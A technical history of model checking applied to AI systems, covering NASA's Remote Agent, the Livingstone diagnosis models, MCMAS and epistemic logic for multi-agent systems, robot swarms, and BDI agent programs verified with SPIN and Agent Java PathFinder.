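In the weekend model, the group made the counter return to 0 after reaching 2. This keeps the model small, but nobody proved that it was safe, and it can change the program's behavior. If exactly three events arrive between two checks of the counter, the counter has the same value as before, so the thread in the model waits as if nothing had happened, while the real program would detect the events.

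The group later applied a more careful method called predicate abstraction to the same code. A predicate is a statement about the variables that is either true or false. The thread never uses the actual number of events, only whether its own count equals the event's counter. The method therefore removes both numbers and keeps a single true/false variable, here called "same". Each statement that used the numbers becomes a statement about this variable:

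| In the original program | In the abstract program |
|---|---|
| test whether the two counts are equal | test whether "same" is true |
| copy the event's counter into the thread's count | set "same" to true |
| add 1 to the event's counter, if the counts were equal | set "same" to false |
| add 1 to the event's counter, if the counts were different | set "same" to either value |

The last row loses information. When the two counts differ, adding 1 to the counter makes them equal only if the thread's count was one ahead. The variable "same" does not distinguish these cases, so the model checker has to try both values. In the real program the thread's count is never ahead, so one of the two choices is impossible and could lead to a spurious counterexample. Adding a predicate that records which count is larger fixes this, and the group did add predicates of this sort.

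A tool generated the new statements automatically. The user named the variables to remove and the predicates to replace them with. The tool then used a program that checks whether logical formulas are valid to determine how each original statement affects each predicate. The result is sound, but if the user picks poor predicates, it produces too many spurious counterexamples to be useful.

### Livingstone's model of the spacecraft

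Livingstone posed a different problem because its model of the spacecraft was already finite-state. For each component, engineers listed its possible modes, including failures, and the conditions for moving between them. Measurements took only a few values, such as low, nominal and high.

Pecheur and Simmons, in *From Livingstone to SMV*, give a valve as an example. It has four modes: open, closed, stuck open and stuck closed. The flow through it can be off, low, nominal or high, and the incoming command can be open, close or nothing. Their program translated such descriptions into the language of SMV, a model checker from Carnegie Mellon University that uses binary decision diagrams. One line of the result is

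```
INVAR  mode=closed -> flow=off
```

which means that nothing flows through a closed valve. Another line states that a closed valve that receives the command to open will next be open or have failed. The translator also converted the properties to check, and it was designed to turn SMV's counterexamples back into Livingstone's terms, so that engineers would not have to learn SMV.

One valve has 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 combinations of mode, flow and command, before the constraints rule some out. Thirty independent valves would have about 10^50. The Livingstone model of an experimental plant for making rocket fuel from the atmosphere of Mars is also about that size, and SMV could check it in less than a minute. Pecheur, in *Verification of Intelligent Control Software*, later gives 10^17 states for one version of the model and about 10^55 for the latest.

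These numbers are far larger than the 200,000 states of the executive's model, but the plant was easier to check. The executive's threads go through long sequences of steps whose order matters. A valve or a tank mostly responds to commands, and any component can fail at any time. The plant's model therefore has very many possible next states at each point, but it can reach every one of its states within three moves. Binary decision diagrams suit such a model because they handle whole sets of states at once.

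Many of the checks resembled those for expert systems. In each mode, exactly one of the conditions for the next move must hold at any time. If two hold, the model specifies two different next modes, like conflicting rules in an expert system. If none holds, the model is incomplete. A model checker avoids some of the older checkers' false alarms by checking only states the model can reach. In the Deep Space 1 models, which were several thousand lines long, the translator and SMV found several minor bugs that extensive testing had missed.

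Engineers had already simplified Livingstone's model for Livingstone's own purposes, so nobody had to simplify it for the model checker. Apart from the change of language, SMV checked the same model that Livingstone's engine used. Its results therefore applied more directly to the software than results about the executive, whose Promela model was a separate description that might differ from the program. Checking Livingstone's model still left open whether it described the real valves correctly.

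### Checking what a planner may plan

The planner's models were also declarative, and consisted of many constraints whose combined effect was hard to foresee. Researchers at Ames tried model checking on a small planner model for an autonomous robot. They translated it by hand for three model checkers and found several flaws that testing had missed. SMV took 0.05 seconds, while SPIN and Murphi, a checker from Stanford University, each took about 30 seconds. Pecheur's explanation is much the same as for Livingstone, that the constraints allowed a great many states at any time, and SPIN and Murphi had to list them one by one. All three translations left out the model's timing information, a serious omission for a planner that has to schedule tasks.

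A later project at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory automated the translation for another planner and used SPIN again. In *Automated Testing of Planning Models*, Havelund, Groce and colleagues illustrate this with a rover that drills, stores its results and sends them to a spacecraft. They used SPIN to check the claim that no run ends with the results being sent. A counterexample is a plan that does send them, so the model checker acts as a planner. The first plan it produced sent the results before the rover had drilled, because the model did not require the memory to contain any data. After they corrected this, SPIN found no plan. Drilling used 70 units of power and sending used 30. The rover started with 75 and could gain 25 by charging, which would have been just enough, but the battery was not allowed to fall below 10.

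### What stayed out of reach

All these results concern models, and the model of the executive was the least reliable. Nobody proved that the simplifications of 1997 preserved the errors in the Lisp code, and Havelund and colleagues acknowledge that simplifying may have removed some errors along with the details. The model also had only a few tasks, and Pecheur points out that a property can hold for four components and fail for five. The 1997 study is therefore much better evidence of errors than of their absence. Each error SPIN reported could be traced back to the Lisp and confirmed, but a clean result would not have shown that the Lisp was free of errors.

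For Livingstone and the planner, the main gap in verification was the engine. A correct model did not guarantee a correct answer, because the engines searched by rules of thumb and could miss a solution that existed. The planner did this in the last months before the flight, when most of the new problems the team found were cases in which it worked as designed but ran out of time before finding a plan. Checking the constraints in its model would not have revealed these problems.

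Checking an engine together with its model would have required a second model, covering the engine and all its data. Pecheur thought this second model would be too laborious and error-prone to build, and the data too large for a search to make much progress. Theorem proving seemed more suitable for the engines because they used well-documented algorithms and seldom changed. Bernard and colleagues also concluded from the deadlock that NASA should verify its engines formally. Their own tests had concentrated on the models and covered the engines mainly as a side effect. They argued that the cost of verification could be spread over many missions.

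Pecheur and colleagues at Ames tried a compromise with a tool called Livingstone PathFinder, which ran the real Livingstone engine against a simulated spacecraft. A script listed the possible commands and faults, and the tool worked through every sequence the script allowed, going back to earlier points to try the alternatives. At each step it compared the faults in the simulation with Livingstone's diagnosis. They used it on a 535-component model of the fuel system of the X-34, an experimental space vehicle. Because the tool involved no translation, any error it found was in the real engine or its model. But the tool was slower than checking an abstract model and covered only the scenarios in the script.

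Even this compromise depended on the controller staying the same after the check. Pecheur noted that verifying a system in advance becomes problematic if it keeps learning in service, as some neural networks do, including those in NASA's work on flight control. One possible answer was to verify each change on board before it took effect, within the time and memory available on the spacecraft.

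## Finite-state models of multi-agent systems, 1995 to 2017

Remote Agent was a single controller, and NASA checked properties of what it did. Many other AI systems consist of several agents, meaning programs or robots that act on their own information, and the requirements for these systems often concern what the agents know. For example, a protocol may have to ensure that a certain agent never knows a certain fact, or a sender may have to repeat a message until it knows that the message has arrived. Temporal logic has no operator for "knows", so researchers added one and used a kind of finite-state model in which knowledge has an exact meaning.

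These models are interpreted systems, which Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi popularised in their 1995 book *Reasoning about Knowledge*. *MCMAS* (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2015) describes a model checker for them that first appeared in 2003. Alessio Lomuscio took part in much of this work and later wrote the 2017 paper on ReLU networks with Maganti.

An interpreted system gives each agent four things:

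- a finite set of local states, which contain all the information the agent has
- a finite set of actions
- a protocol, which lists the actions the agent may take in each local state
- a transition function, which gives the agent's next local state from its current one and the actions that all the agents take at that step

One extra agent, the environment, stands for everything else, such as a communication channel. A global state consists of one local state for each agent, including the environment.

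An agent knows a fact in a global state if the fact holds in every reachable global state where the agent's local state is the same, since the agent cannot tell these states apart. "Agent i knows φ" is written K_i φ, and a logic with such operators is an epistemic logic. The analyst uses this definition to describe the agent, and the agent itself does not have to reason about anything.

### The bit-transmission problem

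In a standard example, a sender tries to deliver one bit, 0 or 1, to a receiver over a channel that may lose messages in either direction but never changes them. The sender sends the bit at every step until it gets an acknowledgement. The receiver does nothing until the bit arrives, and then sends an acknowledgement at every step.

In Lomuscio and colleagues' model, the sender's local state records the bit and whether an acknowledgement has arrived, which gives four local states. The receiver has three: empty, 0 and 1. Neither agent can see the state of the channel, so we can leave it out here. The system can reach six of the 4 × 3 = 12 combinations.

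| State | Sender's bit | Acknowledgement arrived? | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | 0 | no | empty |
| B0 | 0 | no | 0 |
| C0 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| A1 | 1 | no | empty |
| B1 | 1 | no | 1 |
| C1 | 1 | yes | 1 |

The system starts in A0 or A1. It moves from A to B when the channel delivers the bit, and from B to C when the channel delivers an acknowledgement. Otherwise the system stays where it is.

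The formula K_S K_R (bit = 0), "the sender knows that the receiver knows that the bit is 0", is true in state C0. The sender's local state there is "bit 0, acknowledgement arrived", which occurs in no other reachable state, so we only need to check that the receiver knows the bit in C0. The receiver's local state in C0 is 0, which occurs only in B0 and C0. The bit is 0 in both, so the receiver knows it.

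The formula is false in B0, even though the receiver already has the bit. The sender has the same local state in B0 as in A0, so it cannot rule out A0. In A0 the receiver does not know the bit, because the receiver is empty both there and in A1, where the bit is 1.

The requirement on the protocol is that whenever an acknowledgement has arrived and the bit is 0, the sender knows that the receiver knows this:

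AG ((ack ∧ bit = 0) ⇒ K_S K_R (bit = 0))

The requirement holds, because C0 is the only state that meets the condition. Lomuscio and Raimondi also tested it with two kinds of faulty receiver in *MCMAS*, the paper on the tool's first documented release. The requirement still holds if the receiver sometimes forgets to acknowledge the bit. It fails if the receiver may send an acknowledgement before it has the bit, because the sender can then have an acknowledgement while the receiver still lacks the bit.

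Common knowledge is a stronger requirement, which means that everybody knows the fact, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. The two agents never reach it. In C0 the receiver cannot rule out B0, because it does not know whether its acknowledgement got through. In B0 the sender cannot rule out A0, and in A0 the receiver cannot rule out A1, where the bit is 1. This agrees with a result in epistemic logic that agents cannot gain common knowledge over a faulty channel.

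### What a group of agents can ensure

With several agents, we may also want to know what some of them can bring about when the others do not cooperate. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) therefore replaces the letters A (all futures) and E (at least one future) with the operator ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩, where Γ is a group of agents. ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩ F p means that the agents in Γ can ensure that p eventually holds, whatever the other agents do. If Γ contains every agent, the operator means the same as E, because there are no other agents to interfere.

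This operator must be interpreted carefully when agents have incomplete information, as Lomuscio and Raimondi show with a card game. The deck has an ace, a king and a queen, where the ace beats the king, the king beats the queen, and the queen beats the ace. The dealer gives the player one card and takes another, and the player may then keep the card or change it for the third. In every deal, one of the two choices wins. For example, a player with an ace beats a king by keeping the ace, and beats a queen by changing the ace for the king. So ⟨⟨player⟩⟩ F win is true if it means only that a winning choice always exists.

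But the player cannot see the dealer's card, so the two deals with an ace look the same to the player. They need opposite choices, so the player can win every time only by guessing correctly. MCMAS has an option to exclude such guesses by considering only uniform strategies, in which an agent always takes the same action in the same local state. With this option, the formula is false. This result is usually more useful to designers, who want to know what agents can achieve with the information they have.

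Uniform strategies take more work to verify because MCMAS has to check a separate model for each way of fixing the agents' choices. In the card game there are two choices for each of three cards, so there are 2^3 = 8 models. For an agent with two choices in each of 20 local states, there are 2^20, or more than a million.

When a group has a strategy, the model checker can often return it. Lomuscio and colleagues illustrate this with an old story about a Chinese general, Tian Ji, who races three horses against a king's. The king's fast, medium and slow horses each beat the general's horse of the same class, and the king races them in that order. MCMAS finds that the general can win and outputs the strategy. The general loses the first race with his slow horse, then wins with his fast horse against the king's medium one and with his medium horse against the king's slow one.

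### Computing with sets of states

MCMAS checks a formula from its innermost parts outward, computing the set of reachable states in which each part is true. The system satisfies the formula if the set for the whole formula contains all the initial states.

To find the states where K_i φ is true, the algorithm starts with the states where φ is false, adds every reachable state that agent i cannot tell apart from one of them, and takes the states that remain. In the example, "bit = 0" is false in A1, B1 and C1. The receiver cannot tell A0 from A1, so K_R (bit = 0) is true only in B0 and C0. The sender cannot tell B0 from A0, where K_R (bit = 0) is false, so K_S K_R (bit = 0) is true only in C0.

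Common knowledge requires repeating this step with both agents until nothing changes:

| Round | State added | Why |
|---|---|---|
| start | A1, B1, C1 | the bit is 1 |
| 1 | A0 | the receiver cannot tell it from A1 |
| 2 | B0 | the sender cannot tell it from A0 |
| 3 | C0 | the receiver cannot tell it from B0 |
| 4 | none | |

The set now contains all six states, so it is not common knowledge in any state that the bit is 0. A set that another round would leave unchanged is a fixed point of the step.

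The checker handles temporal and strategic operators in the same way. For ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩ F p, it starts with the set of states where p holds. It then adds every state in which the group has a joint action that leads into the set whatever the others do, and repeats this until no more states can be added. For "the group can ensure that p always holds", it starts with the same set and removes the states in which the group cannot keep the system inside the set.

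Each round except the last adds or removes at least one state, so the number of rounds is at most one more than the number of states. If strategies need not be uniform, the time therefore grows only polynomially with the number of states. Lomuscio and colleagues note that adding knowledge to temporal logic or ATL does not increase the complexity of model checking. Model checking is still difficult because of state explosion.

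MCMAS therefore stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams, as does SMV, the checker that NASA used on Livingstone's models. The diagrams also make knowledge efficient to handle. To find all the states that agent i cannot tell apart from those in a set, MCMAS removes from the set's diagram every variable that is not part of agent i's local state. The resulting diagram describes only what agent i can see, and MCMAS selects the reachable states that match it.

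All this assumes that an agent's knowledge depends only on its current local state. One alternative is perfect recall, where agents remember everything they have observed. Combining perfect recall with ATL makes the verification problem undecidable, so no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. A modeller can still give agents a limited memory by adding variables to their local states.

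### Sizes, times and other checkers

The number of agents alone is a poor guide to how hard a model is to check. In the muddy children puzzle, children see the mud on each other's foreheads but not on their own. They work out whether they are muddy from what the others say in repeated rounds of questions. MCMAS took about 17 minutes to check a version with 120 children. In another puzzle, 100 prisoners can communicate only by switching a light on or off in a room that they visit one at a time. Checking a version with only 25 prisoners took between 1.7 and 2.4 hours, depending on the order of the variables in the diagrams.

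Lomuscio and colleagues compared checkers on the dining cryptographers, a protocol for anonymous messages. Some cryptographers learn that someone has already paid for their dinner. They want to find out whether one of them or their employer paid, without revealing which cryptographer it was. Each tosses a coin that only they and the neighbour on their right can see. Each then announces whether the two coins they can see are the same or different, except that a cryptographer who paid says the opposite. Every coin counts towards two announcements, so the number of "different" answers is even if everyone tells the truth, and odd if one of them paid. The protocol must let a cryptographer who did not pay learn whether one of the others did, but not who.

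The table gives the time in seconds that three checkers took, with a limit of 24 hours.

| Cryptographers | MCMAS | MCK | MCTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 75 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 47,937 | 35 |
| 50 | 13 | over the limit | 72 |
| 60 | 14 | over the limit | over the limit |

MCK, released in 2004, was the first checker to use binary decision diagrams for properties about time and knowledge. It was much slower than MCMAS in this comparison but offered more definitions of knowledge, including a limited form of perfect recall for a single agent. It could also handle probabilities, but not ATL. MCTK extended NuSMV, a widely used checker for temporal logic, to check properties about knowledge. It did not support ATL and could not produce counterexamples for properties about knowledge.

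A second comparison, with NuSMV itself, tested only temporal properties. NuSMV was faster than MCMAS for 100 cryptographers (118 seconds against 186) but slower for 200 (2,560 seconds against 841). The developers of MCMAS ran all these tests and adapted the models themselves, and they expected NuSMV to be faster on other examples. The results are reasonable evidence that a checker for agents can be about as fast as an ordinary one, but not that MCMAS was generally the fastest.

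The results also show quick progress. The 2006 paper reports eight hours for eight cryptographers, while the later version took a tenth of a second for ten. Part of the speedup probably came from a smaller model, which used 93 yes-or-no variables for ten cryptographers, while the earlier model used 121 for eight.

VerICS instead used bounded model checking, which fixes a number of steps, k, and builds a formula that can be made true exactly when some run of at most k steps violates the requirement. The formula has a separate copy of each variable for every step. A SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, then searches for such a run. If it finds none, the checker can increase k. This method can find a short counterexample without computing all the reachable states. Finding no counterexample does not prove the system safe, as with the flag program searched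 to a depth of three. VerICS also handled real-time properties. In published comparisons, neither approach was better on every example, and researchers later combined the two.

### Any number of agents

A proof for 60 cryptographers does not cover 61. This is a serious limitation for robot swarms, whose designers may not know how many robots will take part or how many will break down. Checking every size separately would never end. The general problem of verifying a system for any number of agents, called parameterised verification, is undecidable.

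Some systems, however, have a cutoff, a number of agents that is enough to decide the question for all larger numbers. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, found a class of systems whose cutoff is easy to determine. In these systems, all the agents are copies of one template, and each action is either one that a single agent takes alone or one that all the agents take together. The cutoff is the number of different agents that the property mentions.

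In their example, robots move along parallel tracks and stop when their inaccurate position sensors show 3 or more. One property is that whenever robot i has stopped, it knows that robot j is within the goal region. This property refers to two robots, so checking it for two robots is enough.

The proof first shows that the moves of robots 1 and 2 in a larger system form a possible run of the two-robot system, with pauses while the other robots move. It then extends any run of the two-robot system to a run of the larger system by having every extra robot copy each solo move of robot 1 immediately afterwards. The extra robots are then always in the same local state as robot 1 when a joint action is due, so they never block the action. The copied moves also appear as pauses in the run of robots 1 and 2. The logic must leave out the temporal operator "next" because a formula could use it to count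 the pauses, and therefore the robots.

Checking two robots took under 0.1 seconds and proved the property for any number of robots. Checking 60 robots directly took 868 seconds and covered about 3.6 × 10^57 states. For 90 robots, MCMAS had not finished building the model after an hour. But the class of systems the method covers excludes many realistic ones, because an agent cannot react differently depending on what the environment does.

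### Swarms that lose a robot

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, relaxed this restriction so that they could study the alpha algorithm. This algorithm is meant to keep a swarm together using only short-range wireless sensors. A robot counts as connected if enough others are within range, and it follows four rules:

| Mode | Connected? | What the robot does |
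|---|---|---|
| forward | yes | moves forward |
| forward | no | turns around and switches to coherence mode |
| coherence | no | moves forward |
| coherence | yes | turns left or right at random and switches to forward mode |

They checked whether every robot knows that it will be connected infinitely often, so that no robot ever gets lost for good.

Their method keeps one robot as it is and replaces all the others, however many there are, with a single abstract agent. The abstract agent records only which local states contain at least one robot. When a robot leaves a local state, the record does not show whether it was the last one there, so the model allows both possibilities. Every run of every real swarm has a counterpart in this model, so if the property holds in the model, it holds for swarms of every size.

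If the property fails in the abstract model, the counterexample may be spurious. The tool then looks for a cutoff, a size at which a real swarm can do everything the model can. It compares larger and larger swarms with the model until it finds one, but the search may never end, because some swarms have no cutoff.

For the alpha algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid whose opposite edges join, the property failed in the abstract model. After about nine minutes, the tool found a cutoff of three robots. Checking three robots took another 15 seconds, and the property failed again, so it fails for every swarm of three or more. In the counterexample, two robots start east, stay connected and keep going east, while the third starts west. The third loses contact, turns around and follows, but it never catches up because all the robots move at the same speed.

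Other researchers had already found this failure with exactly three robots. They could not rule out that larger swarms would stay together, which seems plausible since each robot would have more neighbours. Direct checking would not have answered the question either, because it took 197 seconds for five robots and ran out of time for seven.

A swarm may also behave well only once it is large enough. In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, published the same year, Kouvaros and Lomuscio gave a procedure for finding the swarm size from which a property always holds. Unlike the search for a cutoff, the procedure always ends, because it looks for a size above which either the property or its negation holds for every swarm. But that size depends on the property, so each new property needs a new calculation.

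They applied the procedure to the beta algorithm, in which a robot also takes into account whether its neighbours can still see a robot that it has lost. The property was that every robot knows it will eventually be permanently connected to all the others. They calculated a threshold of 16 robots and concluded that the property fails for swarms of 16 or more, so such a swarm may not settle into a stable cluster. But they had not yet built a tool for the procedure and write only that a model checker "would return false" for 16 robots, so this result is less secure than the one for the alpha algorithm.

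Robots in a swarm break down, so in *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio added faults to the template, such as a variable that sticks at its current value or flips to the opposite one. They then asked whether a property still holds in a swarm of any size, as long as the proportion of faulty robots stays below a given limit. A designer can also ask for recovery, meaning that the property may fail for a while after a fault but must eventually hold again. *Parameterised model checking for alternating-time temporal logic* (2016) extended the approach to properties about what groups of agents can ensure.

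Finding a cutoff still takes expert work for each new class of systems. *Regular Model Checking Approach to Knowledge Reasoning over Parameterized Systems (technical report)* (2021) makes this point about cutoff methods in general and presents a method that needs no cutoff. The method automatically solved the muddy children puzzle for any number of children, whereas MCMAS had to check each number separately. However, this method too may run forever on some systems.

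### Agents that handle unbounded data

A system can also have infinitely many states because of its data. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Patrizi (2013), in *Verification of Agent-Based Artifact Systems*, studied agents that work on shared business records such as purchase orders. New orders keep arriving with new numbers, so even two agents can produce infinitely many different states. Model checking is undecidable for such systems in general, but a finite abstraction gives exactly the right answers under two conditions:

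- **The system is bounded.** There is a number b such that no reachable state contains more than b different data values. The values may keep changing for ever.
- **The system is uniform.** Its behavior does not depend on the actual values, only on how they relate to each other in the records. A rule may ask whether two order numbers are the same, but not whether one is larger.

The abstraction reuses values. Once an order has left the system, its number can stand for a new order, because no rule depends on the particular number.

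For some formulas, the first condition is enough. These are formulas that do not follow a particular item through time. "At all times, every paid order has an invoice" is one of them, but "every order will eventually be shipped" is not. For these formulas, the abstraction needs at least

b + |C| + N

values, where |C| is the number of constants and N is the sum, over all agents, of the largest number of parameters in any of the agent's actions. Suppose a system never holds more than 10 values at once and has 3 constants, and that the buyer's actions take up to 2 parameters and the seller's up to 1. Then 10 + 3 + 3 = 16 values can replace the infinitely many possible ones.

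Even under both conditions, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the input. The first condition also excludes any system that keeps all its old records, since the number of values then grows without limit. *Parameterised Verification of Infinite State Multi-Agent Systems via Predicate Abstraction* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2017) dealt with unlimited data and an unlimited number of agents together, using predicate abstraction, the method the NASA group had applied to Remote Agent's event counters.

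### Models written by hand

The main objection to this work is that people usually write the models by hand, and the deployed code may differ from them. The same objection applied to NASA's model of the executive. The model of the alpha algorithm has 25 squares and robots that all move at the same speed, and it leaves out collision avoidance. Nobody proved that the program on a real robot matches it.

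The usual reply is that designers can find mistakes before they write the code. This is convincing for the alpha algorithm, because the lost robot follows the rules correctly, so a perfect implementation of them could lose a robot too. Kouvaros and Lomuscio also suggest using their method alongside simulation to study emergent properties. If a behavior appears in simulations of small swarms, the method can show whether it will persist in larger ones.

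Generating models automatically from existing descriptions removes one source of error. Lomuscio and colleagues call writing models of web services by hand error-prone, and describe a compiler that generates them from WS-BPEL, an industry language for combining such services. They used it on a software procurement process with about a million reachable states. MCMAS verified in a few seconds that a client who keeps to the contract knows that either the system is installed correctly or somebody will pay a penalty. Another compiler translated published security protocols, and MCMAS confirmed known bugs in some and verified others. Other researchers exported agent programs to model checkers, which brought the model closer to the code that runs.

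*Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) describes model checking as still the usual approach to verifying multi-agent systems. It considers theorem proving as an alternative because model checkers are limited to particular abstractions and kinds of property. Researchers continue to build new checkers, such as *ATL\*AS* (2025), for strategic properties.

MCMAS is now also used for planning. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) describes ATLantis, a tool that uses MCMAS to generate plans for agents programmed in terms of beliefs, goals and intentions. In one example, two agents look for treasure on a small grid, and each can mine only once. ATLantis uses MCMAS to check whether the two can cooperate to reach the treasure without mining on the way. If they can, ATLantis bases their plan on the strategy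 that MCMAS returns.

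## Verifying agent programs directly, 2002 to 2017

From 2002, a group of researchers, many at the University of Liverpool, model checked agents' own programs instead of handmade models of the agents. They chose BDI agents, whose programs are organised around beliefs (the facts currently in the agent's memory), desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has started to carry out).

### Beliefs, goals and guarded plans

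Here is an invented program for a cleaning robot, in the style of the BDI language AgentSpeak:

```
Belief:   at(hall)
Goal:     clean(kitchen)

Plan 1:   +!clean(Room) : at(Room)      <- vacuum(Room)
Plan 2:   +!clean(Room) : not at(Room)  <- go(Room); !clean(Room)
```

Each plan has three parts. The trigger, +!clean(Room), means the agent has just acquired the goal of cleaning some room. The guard, between the colon and the arrow, is a condition on the agent's beliefs. The body, after the arrow, lists the steps to take.

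An interpreter runs the program by repeating a reasoning cycle. In AgentSpeak, one pass goes like this:

1. The interpreter reads any message from another agent, reads the sensors and updates the beliefs. The robot is still in the hall, so nothing changes.
2. It takes the event that has waited longest. An event is a new goal or a change of belief, and here it is the new goal clean(kitchen).
3. It looks for the first plan whose trigger matches the event and whose guard agrees with the beliefs. Plan 1 does not qualify, because the robot is not in the kitchen. Plan 2 does, so it becomes an intention, with "kitchen" in place of "Room".
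4. It picks an intention and carries out one step of it, in this case go(kitchen).

When the robot arrives, its sensors update its belief to at(kitchen). The second step of plan 2 then raises the cleaning goal again, and this time plan 1 applies.

Unlike knowledge in an interpreted system, a BDI agent's belief is an entry in its memory and can be false. If the location sensor fails, the robot may vacuum the hall while it believes it is in the kitchen.

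Bordini, Dennis and colleagues argued in *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs* (2008) that because such agents make their own decisions, verification has to cover why an agent acted as well as what it did. If an unmanned aircraft turns right just before it would have hit another, a property that mentions only actions holds whether the agent turned because it believed a collision was coming or because its destination happened to lie that way. Properties about beliefs also help to locate the fault when the aircraft does not turn, because they distinguish an agent that ignored a warning from one that never received it.

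### Translating agent programs for SPIN

Wooldridge, Fisher and colleagues (2002) made an early attempt with MABLE, a new programming language for agents. It resembled C, but each agent also had beliefs, desires and intentions, including beliefs about what other agents intended. Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues (2006) explain in *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems* that a compiler translated the program into Promela and the claims about it into temporal logic, and SPIN then checked whether the claims held. The designers considered a language closer to Java but rejected it because they would have had to write an interpreter for it in Promela, and the resulting state explosion would almost certainly have made verification impossible.

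Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2003) translated a restricted version of AgentSpeak, an existing language for programming agents, into Promela and verified properties of a simulated auction. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2004) added a translation into Java. Both translations were automatic, whereas the NASA group had modelled Remote Agent's executive by hand.

The restricted version, AgentSpeak(F), keeps the number of states finite. For the Promela translation, the user sets limits on quantities such as the number of beliefs, waiting events, intentions and unread messages. If a run exceeds a limit, an assertion fails and SPIN stops, so a limit that is too low does not silently remove some of the program's behavior from the check.

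The generated Promela code imitates the whole reasoning cycle. It stores each agent's beliefs, events and intentions in message channels, which it uses as lists. Each of the four parts of the cycle is one indivisible step, and SPIN tries every interleaving of these steps across the agents, so the check covers agents that run at different speeds.

SPIN has no operators for beliefs or intentions, so the translator replaces them with tests on these lists. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2006), in *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, give the definitions:

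- An agent believes a fact if the fact is in its list of beliefs.
- It intends a goal if one of its intentions, running or suspended, is for achieving that goal.
- It desires a goal if it intends it, or if it has adopted the goal but not yet chosen a plan for it.

Their example has two robots on a 5 × 5 grid. The first searches for garbage, carries what it finds to the second and resumes searching. The second stands at an incinerator and burns the garbage it receives. One or two pieces of garbage lie in random places, and the first robot may need up to three attempts to pick one up.

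Model checking exposed a programming error in an early version. The plan for newly found garbage lacked a guard, so the robot reacted to a second piece while still delivering the first. The final version adds the guard `checking(slots)`, so the plan applies only while the robot is searching.

One property also turned out to be wrong. It required that whenever the first robot believes there is garbage where it is, there will eventually be garbage at the incinerator. This can fail even when both robots do their jobs, because the second robot can burn a piece while the first is still standing beside it and has not yet updated its beliefs. If that was the last piece, the first robot still believes there is garbage there, but none will ever arrive again.

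Another of the properties combines an intention with a belief:

<>(I(r1, continue(check)) ∧ B(r1, checking(slots)))

It means that at some point robot r1 intends to continue checking the grid and believes that it is checking. SPIN verified this in 66 seconds, while the Java translation took almost 19 hours.

### Running the interpreter inside the model checker

The Java route used the later version of Java PathFinder. Java compilers produce bytecode, a set of instructions for a virtual machine, which is a program that behaves like a computer. Java PathFinder is a virtual machine that can also return a program to an earlier state. When the program reaches a choice, such as which thread moves next, Java PathFinder saves the state and follows one option, then later returns to the saved state and tries the others. It abandons a path when it reaches a state it has already visited.

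Java PathFinder runs the bytecode itself, so it can handle Java's libraries and complex data structures, which Promela lacks. Users also no longer have to fix most of the size limits in advance. But a single step of an agent may involve a great many bytecode instructions.

Another problem was that a translator for AgentSpeak did not work for other agent languages, such as GOAL or 3APL, and writing one for each language would have been laborious and error-prone. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues therefore built the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL), a set of Java classes for writing interpreters, which they described in *Model checking agent programming languages* (2011). AIL provides beliefs, goals, plans, intentions and the usual rules of a reasoning cycle, which a language designer can combine or replace. An interpreter for GOAL took about two weeks to write, and one for SAAPL, a simpler language,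 took about a week. The researchers also developed their own language, Gwendolen, and used it for most of their later examples.

Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) runs such an interpreter, together with the agent program, inside Java PathFinder. MABLE's designers had thought this kind of arrangement impossible in Promela. It is feasible in AJPF partly because the checker ignores most of what happens inside the interpreter. AJPF normally checks the property only at the end of each reasoning cycle, and it treats much of the work inside the cycle as indivisible. It also leaves out counters and similar bookkeeping when it compares states, because otherwise it would treat states that are the same for the agent as different.

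These savings can be large. In one of Bordini and colleagues' 2008 tests, in which an agent had to pick up an object, plain Java PathFinder took seven minutes and visited 11,080 states, while AJPF took four seconds and visited 11. But users have to avoid properties that depend on what happens in the middle of a cycle. For example, AJPF does not detect a belief that an agent acquires and drops within one cycle.

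### What AJPF could check

AJPF's property language has five basic statements, which users combine with the operators of temporal logic:

- B(a, f): agent a believes f.
- G(a, f): agent a has the goal f.
- I(a, f): agent a intends f, so it has the goal and has chosen a plan for it.
- A(a, f): the last action that changed the environment was f, by agent a.
- P(f): f is true in the environment and agents can perceive it.

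Statements about beliefs cannot be nested. "The sender knows that the receiver knows the bit", which MCMAS can check, has no counterpart in AJPF.

Dennis and colleagues tested AJPF on small systems, including auctions and a simple version of the contract net, a standard protocol for sharing out tasks. In the contract net, a manager asks other agents in turn whether they can do a task and gives it to the first that offers. With three agents available for one task, g, six properties needed between 79 and 294 states. Four of them were:

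| Property | Meaning | States |
|---|---|---|
| <>(I(ag2, g) ∨ I(ag3, g)) | agent 2 or agent 3 eventually intends to do g | 79 |
| <>P(g) | g is eventually done | 106 |
| <>B(ag1, g) | agent 1 eventually believes that g is done | 152 |
| [](G(ag2, g) -> <>A(ag2, g)) | whenever agent 2 has the goal g, it eventually does g | 281 |

In one auction, three agents had 100, 150 and 200 to bid. The third would normally win, but the other two could pool their money and bid 250. The researchers verified, among other properties, that the agent that had formed such a coalition won.

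These examples are small, and the number of states grew exponentially as the researchers added agents. They also repeated the garbage robot example, using a Gwendolen version of the AgentSpeak program, and checked the same property about r1's intention and belief. The table compares the three methods.

| Method | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpeak translated to Promela, checked with SPIN | 333,413 | 66 seconds |
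| AgentSpeak translated to Java, checked with Java PathFinder | 236,946 | almost 19 hours |
| Gwendolen program in AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours |

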